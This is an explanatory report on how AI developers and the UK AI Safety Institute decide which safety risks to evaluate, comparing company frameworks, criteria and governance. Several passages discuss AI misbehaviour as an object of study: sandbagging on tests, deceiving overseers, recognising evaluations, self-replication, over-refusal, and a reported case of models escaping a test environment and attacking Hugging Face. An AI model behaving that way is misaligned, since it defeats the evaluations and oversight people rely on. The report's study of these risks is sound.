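# How AI developers choose which safety risks to evaluate first

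## Why developers must choose, and how Google DeepMind described its choice

Companies such as Google, OpenAI and Anthropic build general-purpose AI models, which answer questions, write text and computer code, interpret images and carry out longer tasks for users. Students, doctors and fraudsters all use the same model, so its developer tries to find out before release what harm it could do. The main tool is the safety evaluation, a test of whether an AI model can cause, or tends to cause, a given kind of harm. A tester typically picks a harm category (such as bias or help with biological weapons), gives the model questions or tasks in that category, and scores the answers.

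Red-teaming is testing in which people or programs deliberately try to make a model behave harmfully, often adapting their tactics to its responses. In answers filed with the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, Google (2025) wrote that its evaluations focus mainly on known risks, while its red-teaming also looks for unknown ones. Developers can write a scored test only for a harm that someone has already thought of. Once people have thought of a few hundred harms, developers have to prioritise, which means deciding which ones get tests first and how much effort each gets.

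### Why nobody tests for everything

In *Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models*, Weidinger, Barnhart and colleagues (2024) describe what takes time in developing an evaluation, though they give no cost figures. A new evaluation normally starts with a pilot to check that it measures what its designers intend. Most then go through several rounds of revision between the model's developers and specialists in the harm. If human raters will provoke or read harmful output, the project needs ethical and legal approval before it starts. At Google DeepMind, Google's AI research company, a committee also checks that the raters get training, can opt out, work limited hours and earn a living wage. Meanwhile, engineers build the labelling tools and protect any sensitive data.

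Finding rare failures takes a lot of computing power. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries, a tester needs about 30,000 answers for a 95% chance of seeing one, and Weidinger and colleagues note that tests for rare harms can strain the systems that run them. Outside testers bring expertise but need early access, computing power and engineers to help them. Google told the OECD that some of the external groups that tested Gemini 1.5 worked on it full-time, while others gave it one or two days a week.

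For other harms, evaluation methods hardly exist. Many evaluations cover only text and do not carry over to models that also handle images, audio and video. Translating English test questions often fails because many harms take different forms in different cultures. Published tests become less reliable as their questions leak into the data developers use to train the next model. Scoring a model on false answers does not show whether users would believe them. Finding that out requires an experiment with people.

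A developer that wanted to test every combination of twenty harm categories, four kinds of input and thirty languages would have 2,400 to cover, and would have to repeat them all for every new version of the model.

### Ranking by expected harm

The standard advice in risk management is to rank risks by expected harm, which is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. Suppose harm A has a one in ten chance of happening this year and would injure 100 people, while harm B has a one in 100,000 chance and would injure ten million. The expected harm is 10 injuries for A and 100 for B, so B ranks first, even though it will almost certainly not happen this year.

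A developer may have complaints and logs for estimating the harm from A, but it has no such data for B. If experts put B's probability anywhere from a hundred times lower to a hundred times higher than assumed, the expected harm of B is between 1 and 10,000 injuries. Whether B outranks A then depends on which expert the developer believes.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes how the company applied its Frontier Safety Framework, a set of rules for severe risks from its most capable models, to Gemini 3 Pro. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, staff used published literature, case studies, expert surveys and their own judgement to estimate how much extra harm could follow if the model helped an attacker. The company calls these estimates highly uncertain because it lacks historical data, but it used them to decide which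 attack scenarios to put first. That seems reasonable up to a point, since a rough order of magnitude can separate a scenario with thousands of victims from one with a handful. The company did not attempt numerical estimates for the risks of AI that speeds up AI research, because those scenarios are abstract and have no precedent.

Even when a risk's expected harm is high, a test for it is worth running only if the result could change what the developer believes or does. Google DeepMind dropped several of its older cybersecurity evaluations because they added little to what its main benchmark of hacking skills already showed.

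### Google DeepMind's account of April 2024

The paper by Weidinger and colleagues gives an unusually direct account of how one developer chose. They all worked at Google DeepMind or Google Research, and they wrote it after testing the first Gemini models. They put established harms (child safety, bias, breaches of privacy) and emerging ones (help with making bioweapons) into a single programme, arguing that the methods and institutions for testing them are largely the same.

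Google DeepMind does not rank risks by expected harm. By its account, developers learn the scale and severity of a hazard by evaluating it, so calculating expected harm beforehand would require numbers that the evaluations are supposed to supply.

Their process starts by identifying risks in two ways. The first is foresight, research that tries to identify harms and likely uses before they occur. Before the launch of Gemini, this meant impact assessments of models still in development and published research that maps the harms of generative AI. They think foresight works best in teams that combine people who understand what is new in the technology with people who understand how harm arises once institutions and ordinary people use it. Some of this research looks backwards, for instance at the historical reasons why AI systems perform worse for marginalised groups. The second way is to monitor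 incidents in which a deployed AI system caused or nearly caused harm. Incidents show whether predicted harms actually happen, and in what form.

To prioritise risks, Google DeepMind wrote safety and usage policies and tested Gemini Ultra, then its largest model, against them. The policies cover areas such as child safety, hate speech, factual accuracy, fairness and inclusion, and harassment. The tests mostly examined the model's outputs as early signs of harm that might follow. Google DeepMind also argues that no single developer should do all the testing, and that each kind of evaluation should go to whoever is best placed to run it.

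As to which risks come first, they name four guides:

- internal governance priorities
- external commitments, such as the voluntary pledge that Google made to the White House in 2023
- foresight about later harms and likely uses
- monitoring of earlier model releases

Internal governance priorities explain the least, because they leave open how the company decided what was urgent. External commitments bring in a ranking that other people negotiated. Foresight and monitoring were already used in the surfacing step, so the same evidence that puts a harm on the list is also a reason to move it up.

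Monitoring produced the most concrete result. It suggested that users would probably ask Gemini about sensitive areas such as medical topics, employment and current affairs, so the teams took particular care that the answers to such questions were appropriate and safe. These are sensitive requests, meaning ordinary questions asked without bad intent where a poor answer can hurt the person who asked. Monitoring can show how often people ask them, and studies of usage records have since measured this. It is much less useful for judging how badly a wrong answer hurts, and estimating expected harm requires both frequency and severity.

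The guides can also conflict. A bioweapon scenario might rank near the top on foresight even though hardly any users ask about one, whereas questions about a rash are common and mostly harmless. Weidinger and colleagues give no rule for such cases, so people presumably settle them in meetings.

Two internal councils steered the work. The Responsibility and Safety Council, a panel of senior staff, reviewed projects on ethical and safety grounds. The AGI Safety Council, led by company co-founder Shane Legg, dealt with extreme risks. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that matches people across most intellectual work. According to Google DeepMind (2025), the AGI Safety Council analysed risks from AGI, recommended safety measures and worked closely with the Responsibility and Safety Council. Both councils could ask for research in areas they considered critical.

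The paper gives one example of a review that changed what the company tested. Reviewers of early multimodal models, which handle images or video as well as text, saw that the company needed better ways to measure discriminatory bias across different combinations of input and output. Researchers then adopted the best existing tests and built new ones for models that turn images or video into text. In one such test, researchers show the model a photograph of a person and ask what level of education the person has. A photograph usually doesn't show this, so a model that answers confidently may be repeating a stereotype, a failure that text-only tests would miss.

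### Two kinds of test, and the problem of timing

Google DeepMind ran two kinds of evaluations on Gemini. The people building the model regularly ran development evaluations on checkpoints, the saved versions of a model in training, to see how each one did against a policy category and what to fix. In assurance evaluations, which informed the decision on release, testers covered only critical safety categories and withheld their prompts from the development team.

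The secrecy guards against two known problems. The first is that test questions may leak into the training data, so the model has already seen them. The second is Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. A team that tunes a model against a fixed set of hostile prompts can end up with a model that refuses those prompts and little else. The word "critical" matters for prioritisation because a harm category can have a development test and still be left out of the independent check before release.

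Developers must also choose when to test. Google DeepMind relates this choice to the Collingridge dilemma, named after David Collingridge, author of *The Social Control of Technology*. People understand a technology's harms best after it is fully developed and in use, when it has become hard to change. During training, a developer can still reshape a model but has to guess which harms matter. Good evidence comes later, from millions of users who already depend on the product.

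Weidinger and colleagues respond by testing at several points. Tests during training give the developer the most influence over the model, but they need measures that can predict harm long before it occurs, and developing those takes research. Tests after release measure harm that has already happened, including harm from unforeseen combinations of model and product, and the developer can still add filters, retrain or slow the rollout. Testing at several points does not resolve the dilemma, but it explains why the company wanted monitoring as well as foresight, which is nearly all a developer has to go on early, when changes are easy to make.

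### How far the account can be trusted

This is a company's description of itself. It is good evidence that these considerations were in use and that staff thought them worth writing down, but poor evidence of how much each one counted. The paper gives no weights for the four guides, no budgets for the harm categories, and no list of harms that the company considered but left untested. Readers learn that medical questions got particular attention, but not whether two people or fifty worked on them.

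Parts of the paper go against the company's interest, which makes it easier to believe. It says that significant gaps in safety evaluation remain, and that some risks will probably turn out to have been overestimated and others underestimated or missed. It also urges the field to "measure what matters, not what is easy to measure", which suggests that easy measurements are crowding out more important ones.

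A year later, in April 2025, a Google spokesperson used the same terms, telling Fortune (2025) that Gemini 2.5 Pro had gone through development evaluations and assurance evaluations before release. Google had not yet published a model card, the document in which a developer reports a model's tests and limits, and still had not done so a week later. Outsiders therefore knew which two kinds of evaluation had taken place but had no model card showing which harms they covered.

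### What Google has published since

Google's later documents add detail, mostly about how it narrows a long list of risks. Google's *Responsible AI Progress Report* (February 2025) describes a taxonomy of risks that draws on more than 300 of its own research papers and on outside experts. The taxonomy covers safety, privacy, security, transparency and accountability, and is meant to show which risks matter most for a given launch. Requirements for an application depend on the product, its intended users, its capabilities and the kind of output. For example, an app for minors may have to meet extra requirements, such as parental supervision. In its April 2025 answers to the OECD, Google added that only some of the mapped risks are relevant to test in the model itself, before anyone builds a product on it. Its examples were self-proliferation (a model spreading copies of itself), offensive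 cybersecurity, child safety and persuasion.

In November 2025, Google DeepMind's list of severe risks covered four areas: the weapons category already described, cybersecurity, harmful manipulation, and machine learning research. It selected these because its early research suggested that they were the most likely sources of severe harm. It treated misalignment, the risk that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, as exploratory. Within each area, staff built threat models, which describe who could cause a harm, by what steps, and what the AI model would add. For cybersecurity, they took more than ten of the most damaging attacks of the previous fifteen years, split each into seven phases, and asked one or two specialists per case what each phase had cost the attacker. They then estimated how much of each phase AI could foreseeably automate. For manipulation, they had much less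 information to draw on, so they concentrated on the settings where their own experts thought severe harm was most plausible.

Since September 2025, Google DeepMind has also tried to assess the expected harm that a model adds in the real world, whereas it previously looked mainly at capability in isolation. The earlier Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had set off the early alert for weapons risk, but the newer Gemini 3 Pro did not do so under the revised rules, which the company considers better calibrated to actual harm. The company may well be right, since testers found that Gemini 3 Pro's answers still lacked the detail a poorly resourced attacker would need. But because the model and the rules changed together, it is hard to say how much each contributed to the result.

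Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), from April 2026, adds lower thresholds, called Tracked Capability Levels, for harm that is significant but not severe. They cover weapons risk and a model's ability to evade oversight. Under the framework, a new frontier model gets a full assessment before its first external release. A later version gets another only if it has meaningfully new or better capabilities and the company believes that these could undermine its earlier reasons for calling the risk acceptable. This saves a great deal of testing, but it relies on a less intensive preliminary check to detect changes. By October 2026, the frontier-safety chapters of Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covered weapons, cybersecurity, harmful manipulation and loss of control, the last of which includes both AI research and misalignment.

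On everyday harms, Google's *Progress Report* (2026) lists medical information among the key areas of its content policies, alongside child safety, dangerous content and sexual content. The list does not include employment or current affairs, the other two examples from 2024. Google checks usage logs for new patterns, asks users for feedback and monitors social media and reports from trusted partners. Its adversarial content testing team completed more than 350 exercises in 2025, partly to find risks that standard evaluations miss.

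The governance bodies also appear to have changed, since Google's description of them in that February 2026 report names neither of the 2024 councils. A Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind approves model releases, and an AGI Futures Council, with members from Google's senior management and the board of its parent company Alphabet, advises on long-term risks and opportunities. It is hard to tell how these forums would handle a disagreement over what to test. The 2026 framework has only one paragraph on governance, in which Google DeepMind concedes that its risk assessments will often involve some subjective analysis. An outside commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed the lower thresholds but called the governance section thin, and objected that the framework still relies on internal judgement with limited accountability to anyone outside.

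## Company documents: the written criteria for what gets tested

Google DeepMind named four guides for choosing risks but gave no rule for applying them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version of its policy on severe risks from frontier AI (the most capable models), comes closer to a rule. Its chapter "Deciding where to focus" lists five criteria that a risk must meet before OpenAI commits to measuring the capability behind it at every major release. OpenAI decided to rewrite the policy in August 2026, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, but the 2025 criteria are unusually explicit, and anyone can apply them to a harm.

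### The severity bar and the five criteria

OpenAI's framework covers only severe harm, which it defines as harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or that does economic damage running to hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI set the threshold this high so that the largest risks would get attention in proportion to their size. The company says its other safety work deals with many harms below the threshold.

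Staff begin with what OpenAI calls a holistic risk assessment of a capability, which is something a model can do or help a person do. They use the company's own research and, where appropriate, advice from academics, independent specialists, industry bodies and the US government, as well as legal requirements. If they find a real risk of severe harm, they apply the five criteria:

- Plausible: someone can trace a causal path from the capability to a severe harm.
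- Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests whose results closely track the potential for that harm.
- Severe: at least one plausible threat model in the area reaches the severity bar.
- Net new: without frontier AI, nobody could bring about the same outcome with existing tools, such as those available in 2021. An old crime can still qualify if AI allows a larger scale, a lower cost or a less skilled attacker.
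- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to stop it once the outcome has occurred.

A capability that meets all five criteria becomes a Tracked Category, which OpenAI measures at every covered release and prepares safeguards for in advance. Version 2 has three: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (speeding up AI research). For each category, staff write a threat model and set two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and Critical if it creates an unprecedented route. In the biological and chemical category, a model is High if it gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known threat, compared with the tools of 2021. OpenAI will not release a High model until safeguards sufficiently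 reduce the risk, and a Critical model needs such safeguards during development.

Capabilities that could contribute to severe harm but fail one or more of the criteria can become Research Categories. OpenAI lists five:

- long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction
- sandbagging, which means doing worse on a test than under real conditions
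- autonomous replication and adaptation, in which a model survives, copies itself and gathers resources
- undermining safeguards, for instance by deceiving the people or programs that oversee the model
- nuclear and radiological threats

OpenAI promises to develop threat models and better measurements for these areas and to share summaries of its findings where feasible, but it does not promise to test these areas at every release.

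A risk must meet every criterion to be tracked, but the criteria don't rank risks by expected harm. Probability plays little part, since a risk counts as plausible once someone can describe a causal path. For example, a harm certain to kill 500 people this year has 500 expected deaths, while one with a one in 1,000 chance of killing 5,000 has 5, yet only the second meets the severity threshold. A company might defend this approach by pointing out that nobody knows the probabilities of unprecedented attacks, but a framework that gives probability so little weight cannot show whether a tracked risk deserves more effort than an untracked one.

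The criteria also do not rank the three Tracked Categories. OpenAI ranks risks only within the biological and chemical category, where it tests biological capabilities ahead of chemical ones because a biological attack could do more damage. It uses the biological results as the indicator for both.

### How persuasion came off the list

The first version of OpenAI's framework, issued as a beta in December 2023, tracked a different set of risks: cybersecurity, model autonomy, persuasion, and a combined category of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats (OpenAI, 2023). OpenAI called this the minimal set of tripwires for any catastrophe it could reasonably envision. It said it had grouped the risks this way partly for efficiency and to keep the list short, but it set no formal test for which risks to include.

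OpenAI's criteria for persuasion had four levels. At the lowest, a model could write something about as convincing as a poor article. A Medium model could match ordinary human writing, such as an opinion piece in a reputable newspaper. A High model would match what OpenAI called a "country-wide change agent" and could dramatically affect elections. A Critical model could convince almost anyone to act against their own natural interest. OpenAI's main worry was that a model could supply, almost for free, strong persuasion that normally takes a lot of human effort. The company would release only models that scored Medium or below with safeguards in place, so a High score for persuasion would have held up a release.

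In April 2025, OpenAI dropped persuasion from the risk categories in its Preparedness Framework. It said the framework now covers only risks that meet its definition of severe harm, and that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion". The company also argued that many problems of AI persuasion need solutions across society, and pointed to its support for state laws on labelling AI content. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a summary OpenAI published the same day, says the company would instead handle persuasion risks through its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, through limits on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and through investigations of misuse, including covert influence operations.

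This explanation depends partly on how severity is measured. In 2023 OpenAI thought a highly persuasive model could swing national elections, and in 2025 it did not dispute this. But the threshold for severe harm is defined in deaths, grave injuries and dollars, and a manipulated election might not cause enough of any of these to meet it. A developer that counted damage to democratic government as a severe harm in itself could have kept persuasion on the list with the same five criteria.

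OpenAI's treatment of AI self-improvement also shows how much room the criteria leave for judgment. Faster AI research does not kill anyone directly, but the company tracks it because a rapid and hard-to-follow acceleration could outrun human oversight and have severe, hard-to-predict consequences. That path to mass harm is at least as indirect as the path from persuasion through politics. The two risks do differ, since a loss of control over AI might be impossible to reverse while voters can change their minds. OpenAI may have considered such differences, but it published no comparison of the two risks.

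The 2023 persuasion tests included deception and social engineering, which means tricking people into giving away access or information. Version 2 moved social engineering to long-range autonomy and deception to undermining safeguards, both of which are Research Categories. OpenAI has since put manipulation back on its list of risks.

### Three harms and five criteria

The table applies the criteria to three risks: help with a biological weapon, political persuasion and wrong medical advice. OpenAI has published its conclusions on the first two, but not how it judged each criterion. Its framework does not include an assessment of medical advice, so many of the table's entries are based on an interpretation of the criteria's wording.

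| Criterion | Help with a biological weapon | Political persuasion | Wrong medical advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Pass: a novice gets expert help in the laboratory | Pass for swaying votes, doubtful for mass deaths | Pass: a patient takes the wrong dose |
| Measurable | Pass, but only through substitutes for the real task | Partly: experiments can measure changed opinions, not a changed election | Pass: doctors can grade the answers |
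| Severe | Pass: an epidemic could kill millions | Fail, if only deaths, injuries and money count | Fail for one answer, arguable for a year's total |
| Net new | Pass: novices could not do this with the tools of 2021 | Arguable: propaganda is old, but it was never this cheap | Fail: people already got bad advice from websites and friends |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Pass: nobody can recall an epidemic | Mostly fail: opponents can reply, though a lost election stands | Pass for the patient, fail for the pattern, which a developer can correct |

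The criteria fit biological weapons best. OpenAI's specialists divide making such a weapon into five stages, from idea to release, and test whether a model supplies critical information at each one. They also test whether it can use tools, for example to order materials online. These tests are substitutes for something nobody can ethically try, so whether the risk meets the measurability criterion depends on how well they track the real danger.

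Medical advice could meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. Suppose that 100 million people ask a model about their health in a year, and that one in 50,000 of them is gravely injured by following a wrong answer. That makes 2,000 grave injuries a year, and the definition does not specify that all the victims must be hurt in the same event. The net-new criterion excludes medical advice more clearly, because bad health information existed before 2021, some of those 2,000 people would have found it on a website, and the model's good answers may have saved others. On this reasoning, the five criteria would keep medical advice off the list until someone had shown that the model makes people worse off than the sources they would otherwise use.

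### Does the measurability criterion favour easy tests?

OpenAI requires a risk to be measurable before it goes on the main list, so a grave risk could be left off simply because nobody has worked out how to test for it. Weidinger and colleagues warned against choosing what to measure based on how easy it is to measure.

OpenAI tracked nuclear weapons risk in 2023 but moved it to the Research Categories in 2025, though few harms are more severe. It explained that the expertise needed to build a working weapon is classified, so nobody can fully study the risk outside a classified setting. It also cited physical barriers, such as the difficulty of getting fissile material, which would lower the risk whether or not anyone could measure it. OpenAI still tests whether its models refuse dangerous questions about building weapons, and it planned to consult US security officials about assessing the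 risk.

Ease of measurement cannot fully explain which risks OpenAI chose to test, and severity seems to have counted for more. OpenAI dropped its test for persuasion and kept its test of whether a chatbot would help an amateur to make a pathogen, although persuasion is far easier to measure. Researchers can ask people about their opinions before and after showing them a message written by a model.

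The criterion requires only that OpenAI be able to build a suitable test. But in its summary, the company described the Tracked Categories as areas with "mature evaluations", a stricter condition that would favour dangers researchers have already studied for years. OpenAI left long-range autonomy and autonomous replication off the main list because their threat models were not yet mature enough.

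OpenAI answers the objection with its Research Categories, where it invests in the missing threat models and tests so that a category can move up later. This is reasonable in principle, because people deciding about a release might wrongly rely on the result of a test that doesn't measure a real risk. But the framework sets no deadline for developing a test and no minimum budget. OpenAI promises to review each Research Category periodically, after which its advisers consider whether the evidence justifies a change.

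Delay matters most for sandbagging and undermining safeguards, because these can make tests for every other risk unreliable. If a model deliberately does badly on a biology test, evaluators learn little from the low score about what it could do for an attacker. OpenAI plans either to find ways to draw out the model's full ability or to assume a cautious upper limit on it. Both plans require detecting the problem, and OpenAI considers that measurement immature.

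Tests for tracked risks have weaknesses too. Anthropic's *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023) warned that many existing evaluation suites were poor indicators of a model's capabilities or safety. *Declare and Justify* (2024) argues that safety claims based on evaluations rest on little-examined assumptions about the scope of testing, and that developers should state and defend them. One such assumption for the Tracked Categories is that danger rises with the score.

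The UK government's AI Safety Institute (2024) gave a series of language models 101 questions on microbiology and found that accuracy rose from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. This large gain in knowledge doesn't show how many more people could now grow a dangerous organism. OpenAI tries to narrow this gap between test scores and real-world risk with two layers of testing. Every covered model goes through automated tests, which OpenAI calls scalable evaluations. If OpenAI's advisers want stronger evidence, they can ask for a "deep dive", such as red-teaming by specialists or a study in a real laboratory.

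### Where the everyday harms go

The framework's severity and net-new criteria exclude most of what can go wrong for ordinary users, such as a biased answer about a job applicant, a made-up legal citation or a careless reply to someone in distress. OpenAI says other teams and policies handle these harms, and there is good evidence that this work exists.

The written criteria for what gets tested normally begin with a content or usage policy, which sets out what people may do with the model and how the model should respond. At Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, a team called Safeguards writes the Usage Policy, according to the company's *Building safeguards for Claude*. The policy covers areas such as child safety and election integrity, and gives more detailed guidance for uses in healthcare and finance. To decide what the policy should cover, the team uses its Unified Harm Framework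 to think through how Claude's output might hurt people. The policy is the basis for testing and enforcement.

Testers then turn the rules into prompts. For a rule against encouraging self-harm, they might write several hundred messages, some openly dangerous and some merely sad, and count how often the model answers badly. Developers run many of these tests on each new model and include the scores in its system card, the report they publish with the model. OpenAI's results in the o1 system card, for example, cover disallowed content, made-up facts, bias, and resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). OpenAI reported the Preparedness tests in a separate section.

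When OpenAI tests a model for a Tracked Category, it uses a version that almost never refuses, because it wants to know the most that a determined attacker could get out of the model. Tests of everyday harms usually measure the behavior of the version that users will get. A model might therefore score as dangerous on the first kind of test and safe on the second without either result being wrong.

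Anthropic's guide *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 2026) starts from the second approach. It defines a safety evaluation by a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm, rather than by its specific capabilities. Testers look at whether a response makes harm more or less likely, and how severe that harm would be. In effect, they ask whether the model did the right thing for a particular input. In one of the guide's two examples, a user asks for instructions for hurting themselves. In the other, a user innocently asks for the right dose of a drug, and a wrong answer carries a high risk of unintended harm.

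Anthropic's definition starts from requests and responses, so the drug question fits naturally under it, as it does not under OpenAI's five criteria. The definition also brings back probability and severity, the two parts of expected harm. A tester who followed it would still have to choose among millions of possible questions. Anthropic gives some idea of where to begin by naming three decisions that these tests inform: whether a model is ready to release, which safeguards to release it with, and what the next round of safety training and research should focus on.

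Tests of everyday uses also have to measure over-refusal, which hardly matters for bioweapons. A model that refuses every medical question will never recommend a wrong dose, but it also won't help a worried parent at night. Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, which accompanied a $5 million grant programme for outside research on how AI affects users' wellbeing, asks researchers to measure both harm and over-refusal.

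OpenAI does test for harms below its severity bar, so the reply to the objection is correct but incomplete. The rules for Tracked Categories don't apply to these harms. The Preparedness Framework sets no score for bias or medical accuracy at which OpenAI must hold back a model, and it doesn't require a report on them to senior advisers, though other internal rules may. Version 2 of the framework moved persuasion out of the Tracked Categories. OpenAI still studies how persuasive its models are and investigates misuse, but no level of persuasive ability triggers a decision about release under that version.

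### Anthropic's rules for catastrophic risk

Anthropic's equivalent of the Preparedness Framework is the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, first published in September 2023. In July 2026, Anthropic still listed it under its work on risk assessment, along with a newer Frontier Compliance Framework. An early version of the policy limited its commitments to catastrophic risks. It defined these as large-scale devastation (such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage) that an AI model directly causes and that would not have happened without the model.

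OpenAI's later wording closely resembles Anthropic's. Both companies use thousands of deaths and hundreds of billions of dollars as thresholds, and Anthropic's requirement that the harm would not have happened without the model is similar to OpenAI's "net new" criterion. Anthropic also left misinformation, bias and toxicity to other teams. The two companies therefore drew the line between catastrophic and everyday harms in nearly the same place. Their agreement is only weak evidence that this line is sensible, because OpenAI acknowledges that it took ideas from other developers' frameworks, including Meta's for the five criteria.

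The policy has since changed in character. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that version 3.0 relies on flexibility and on Anthropic making a "strong argument" that its conduct is safe. He concluded that the central principle is trust, because the company can change the contents at any time. He reads the policy as a list of Anthropic's concerns and plans, and expects it to have some influence but sees little in it that would bind the company.

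The first threat model in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is misalignment in high-stakes settings. Anthropic breaks the case for safety into eight claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that the expected harm from the misalignment it already knows about is low, and that its threat modelling is sufficient. It supports some of these claims with evidence from tests, experience with earlier models, and its existing safeguards.

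OpenAI's criteria place the risk of a model deceiving its overseers in a Research Category until someone can measure it properly. Anthropic puts that kind of risk at the front of its report and argues about it using whatever evidence it has. This lets Anthropic address a risk before a good test exists, but outsiders find it harder to tell when an argument has failed than when a score has crossed a threshold. Anthropic lists some ways it could be wrong, including that models may recognise evaluations more often than it believes, and so behave differently in them.

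Anthropic has kept thresholds for some capabilities. After its previous Risk Report, it updated the thresholds for automating AI research and for developing novel biological and chemical weapons. OpenAI's Tracked Categories also include both subjects.

### What the UK institute added: who is able to test

The UK's AI Safety Institute, a government body with no product to sell, also had to choose which risks to test. It was founded in November 2023 and had about two dozen researchers by February 2024. That month, it explained that its initial scope covered areas where the risks were both significant and plausible, and where it had the capability in-house or could work with a partner that did. It acknowledged that this left out other risks, which it was surveying and planned to build the capacity to test.

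The institute chose four areas: misuse (mainly chemical, biological and cyber), societal impacts, autonomous systems, and the strength of developers' safeguards. Its rule depends on expertise, while OpenAI's depends on whether a risk can be measured. The institute's rule invites a similar objection, since a team of biologists and security specialists will find risks in biology and security. But a poor test by people who do not understand the subject may be worse than no test. The institute at least acknowledges that its expertise is limited, a constraint that every developer has and that neither OpenAI's criteria nor Anthropic's early definition mentions.

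"Significant" was also a lower bar than OpenAI's "severe", because the institute tested for everyday bias. In one experiment, its researchers invented profiles of teenagers and asked a language model to act as a friend and recommend careers. When a teenager who liked French and history had affluent parents, the model recommended becoming a diplomat 93% of the time. When the parents were less affluent, it did so 13% of the time and usually suggested becoming a historian. Such advice doesn't kill anyone, and people gave prejudiced career advice before language models existed, so the harm would fail at least two of OpenAI's criteria. The researchers chose careers because biased advice could still cost a person a good deal of income over a working life.

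*Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which the AI Security Institute published under its earlier name, gave a fuller rule. The institute now concentrated on critical risks with the greatest potential for harm, on areas where government has special expertise, such as national security, and on work that would not duplicate what others were doing. It still listed the question of whether AI advice is safe and beneficial under societal impacts. The point about duplication is useful for developers too, because the value of another test depends on who else has already run it.

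The institute also described a way to cover many risks without testing them all equally. Staff first run light, automated tests across a wide range of areas, which takes one to two weeks including checks and reporting. If these show a worrying jump in ability, specialists spend another week or two looking more closely and trying to draw out the model's full capability. They do full red-teaming, and possibly studies with human participants, only if the jump is large or the results are alarming. This can take several weeks. A false negative in the first round is a danger because the model may never get the deeper tests. The institute called this an open scientific question.

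### Who decides at OpenAI

The five criteria use words that require judgement, such as "plausible", "closely" and "feasible", so it matters who applies them. At OpenAI, this is mainly the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of leaders from different parts of the company. It approves the threat models for the Tracked Categories, reviews test results, decides whether a model falls under the framework when this is unclear, and recommends changes to the framework.

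The group only advises. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the final decisions and can do so without the group. Company leaders also appoint the group's members and chair, and members serve one-year terms. In 2023 OpenAI promised to consult the board of directors about these appointments, but version 2 does not include that promise. The board's Safety and Security Committee can demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision where necessary. These powers are a real check, but a board is more likely to use them on a disputed release than on a risk that nobody proposed to track.

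Under the 2023 version, a Preparedness team ran the tests, watched for "unknown unknowns", argued for new categories, and sent a monthly report to the advisory group, company leaders and the board. Version 2 has no separate section on unknown unknowns, and its appendix on decision-making lists duties for the advisory group, company leaders and the board committee, but none for a Preparedness team.

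In August 2026 the team became the subject of a dispute. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July and divided its work by subject among senior staff in existing teams. Different people now oversaw biological risk and cybersecurity, nobody appeared to have lost a job, and the company described the change as streamlining before it sold shares to the public. The change came weeks after OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

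OpenAI denied the central claim. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told Constantin's publication, The Next Web. The spokesperson said research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical capabilities, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report. The Next Web, which had relied on that report, added OpenAI's response and admitted that it should have asked for comment before publishing.

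The two accounts agree that a separate senior person leads each subject. They disagree about whether a team still exists above that level, and outsiders cannot settle this from the statements. Constantin argued that no single team now had an overall view, whereas OpenAI says Jain's does. The spokesperson's three subjects are the three Tracked Categories, and the person leading each one has good reason to improve its tests. But OpenAI did not specify in its statement who decides whether a fourth risk should get some of their staff.

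## Outside commitments: which risks they name and whether companies test for them

A company can shorten its own list of risks, as OpenAI did when it dropped persuasion, but it has less freedom to change a list it has promised others to follow. Weidinger and colleagues counted such commitments among the four guides to Google DeepMind's priorities, and gave Google's 2023 pledge to the White House as their example. Governments have since drawn up several more lists. Some are voluntary commitments, public pledges with no legal penalty for breaking them, and others are backed by law.

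### The White House pledge of 2023

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight promises to the US government. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* contains the full text. The promises ranged from protecting unreleased models against theft to using AI against climate change and cancer. The first one concerned testing. The companies agreed that their own staff and independent experts would red-team every major new model within the pledge's scope, with "significant attention" to five areas:

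- biological, chemical and radiological risks, such as making weapons easier to design or obtain
- cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting software flaws
- the effects of system interaction and tool use, including control of physical systems
- the capacity of models to copy themselves
- societal risks, such as bias and discrimination

The White House announced eight more signatories in September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple joined in July 2024.

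The original pledge applied only to models more powerful overall than the industry's current best, with GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the examples. If "current" meant current at the time of each release, a company that stayed slightly behind the leaders would never have had to red-team anything. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the White House changed the comparison for the September group to the company's own most advanced model. Both versions leave out smaller and cheaper models, which may have more users than the flagship.

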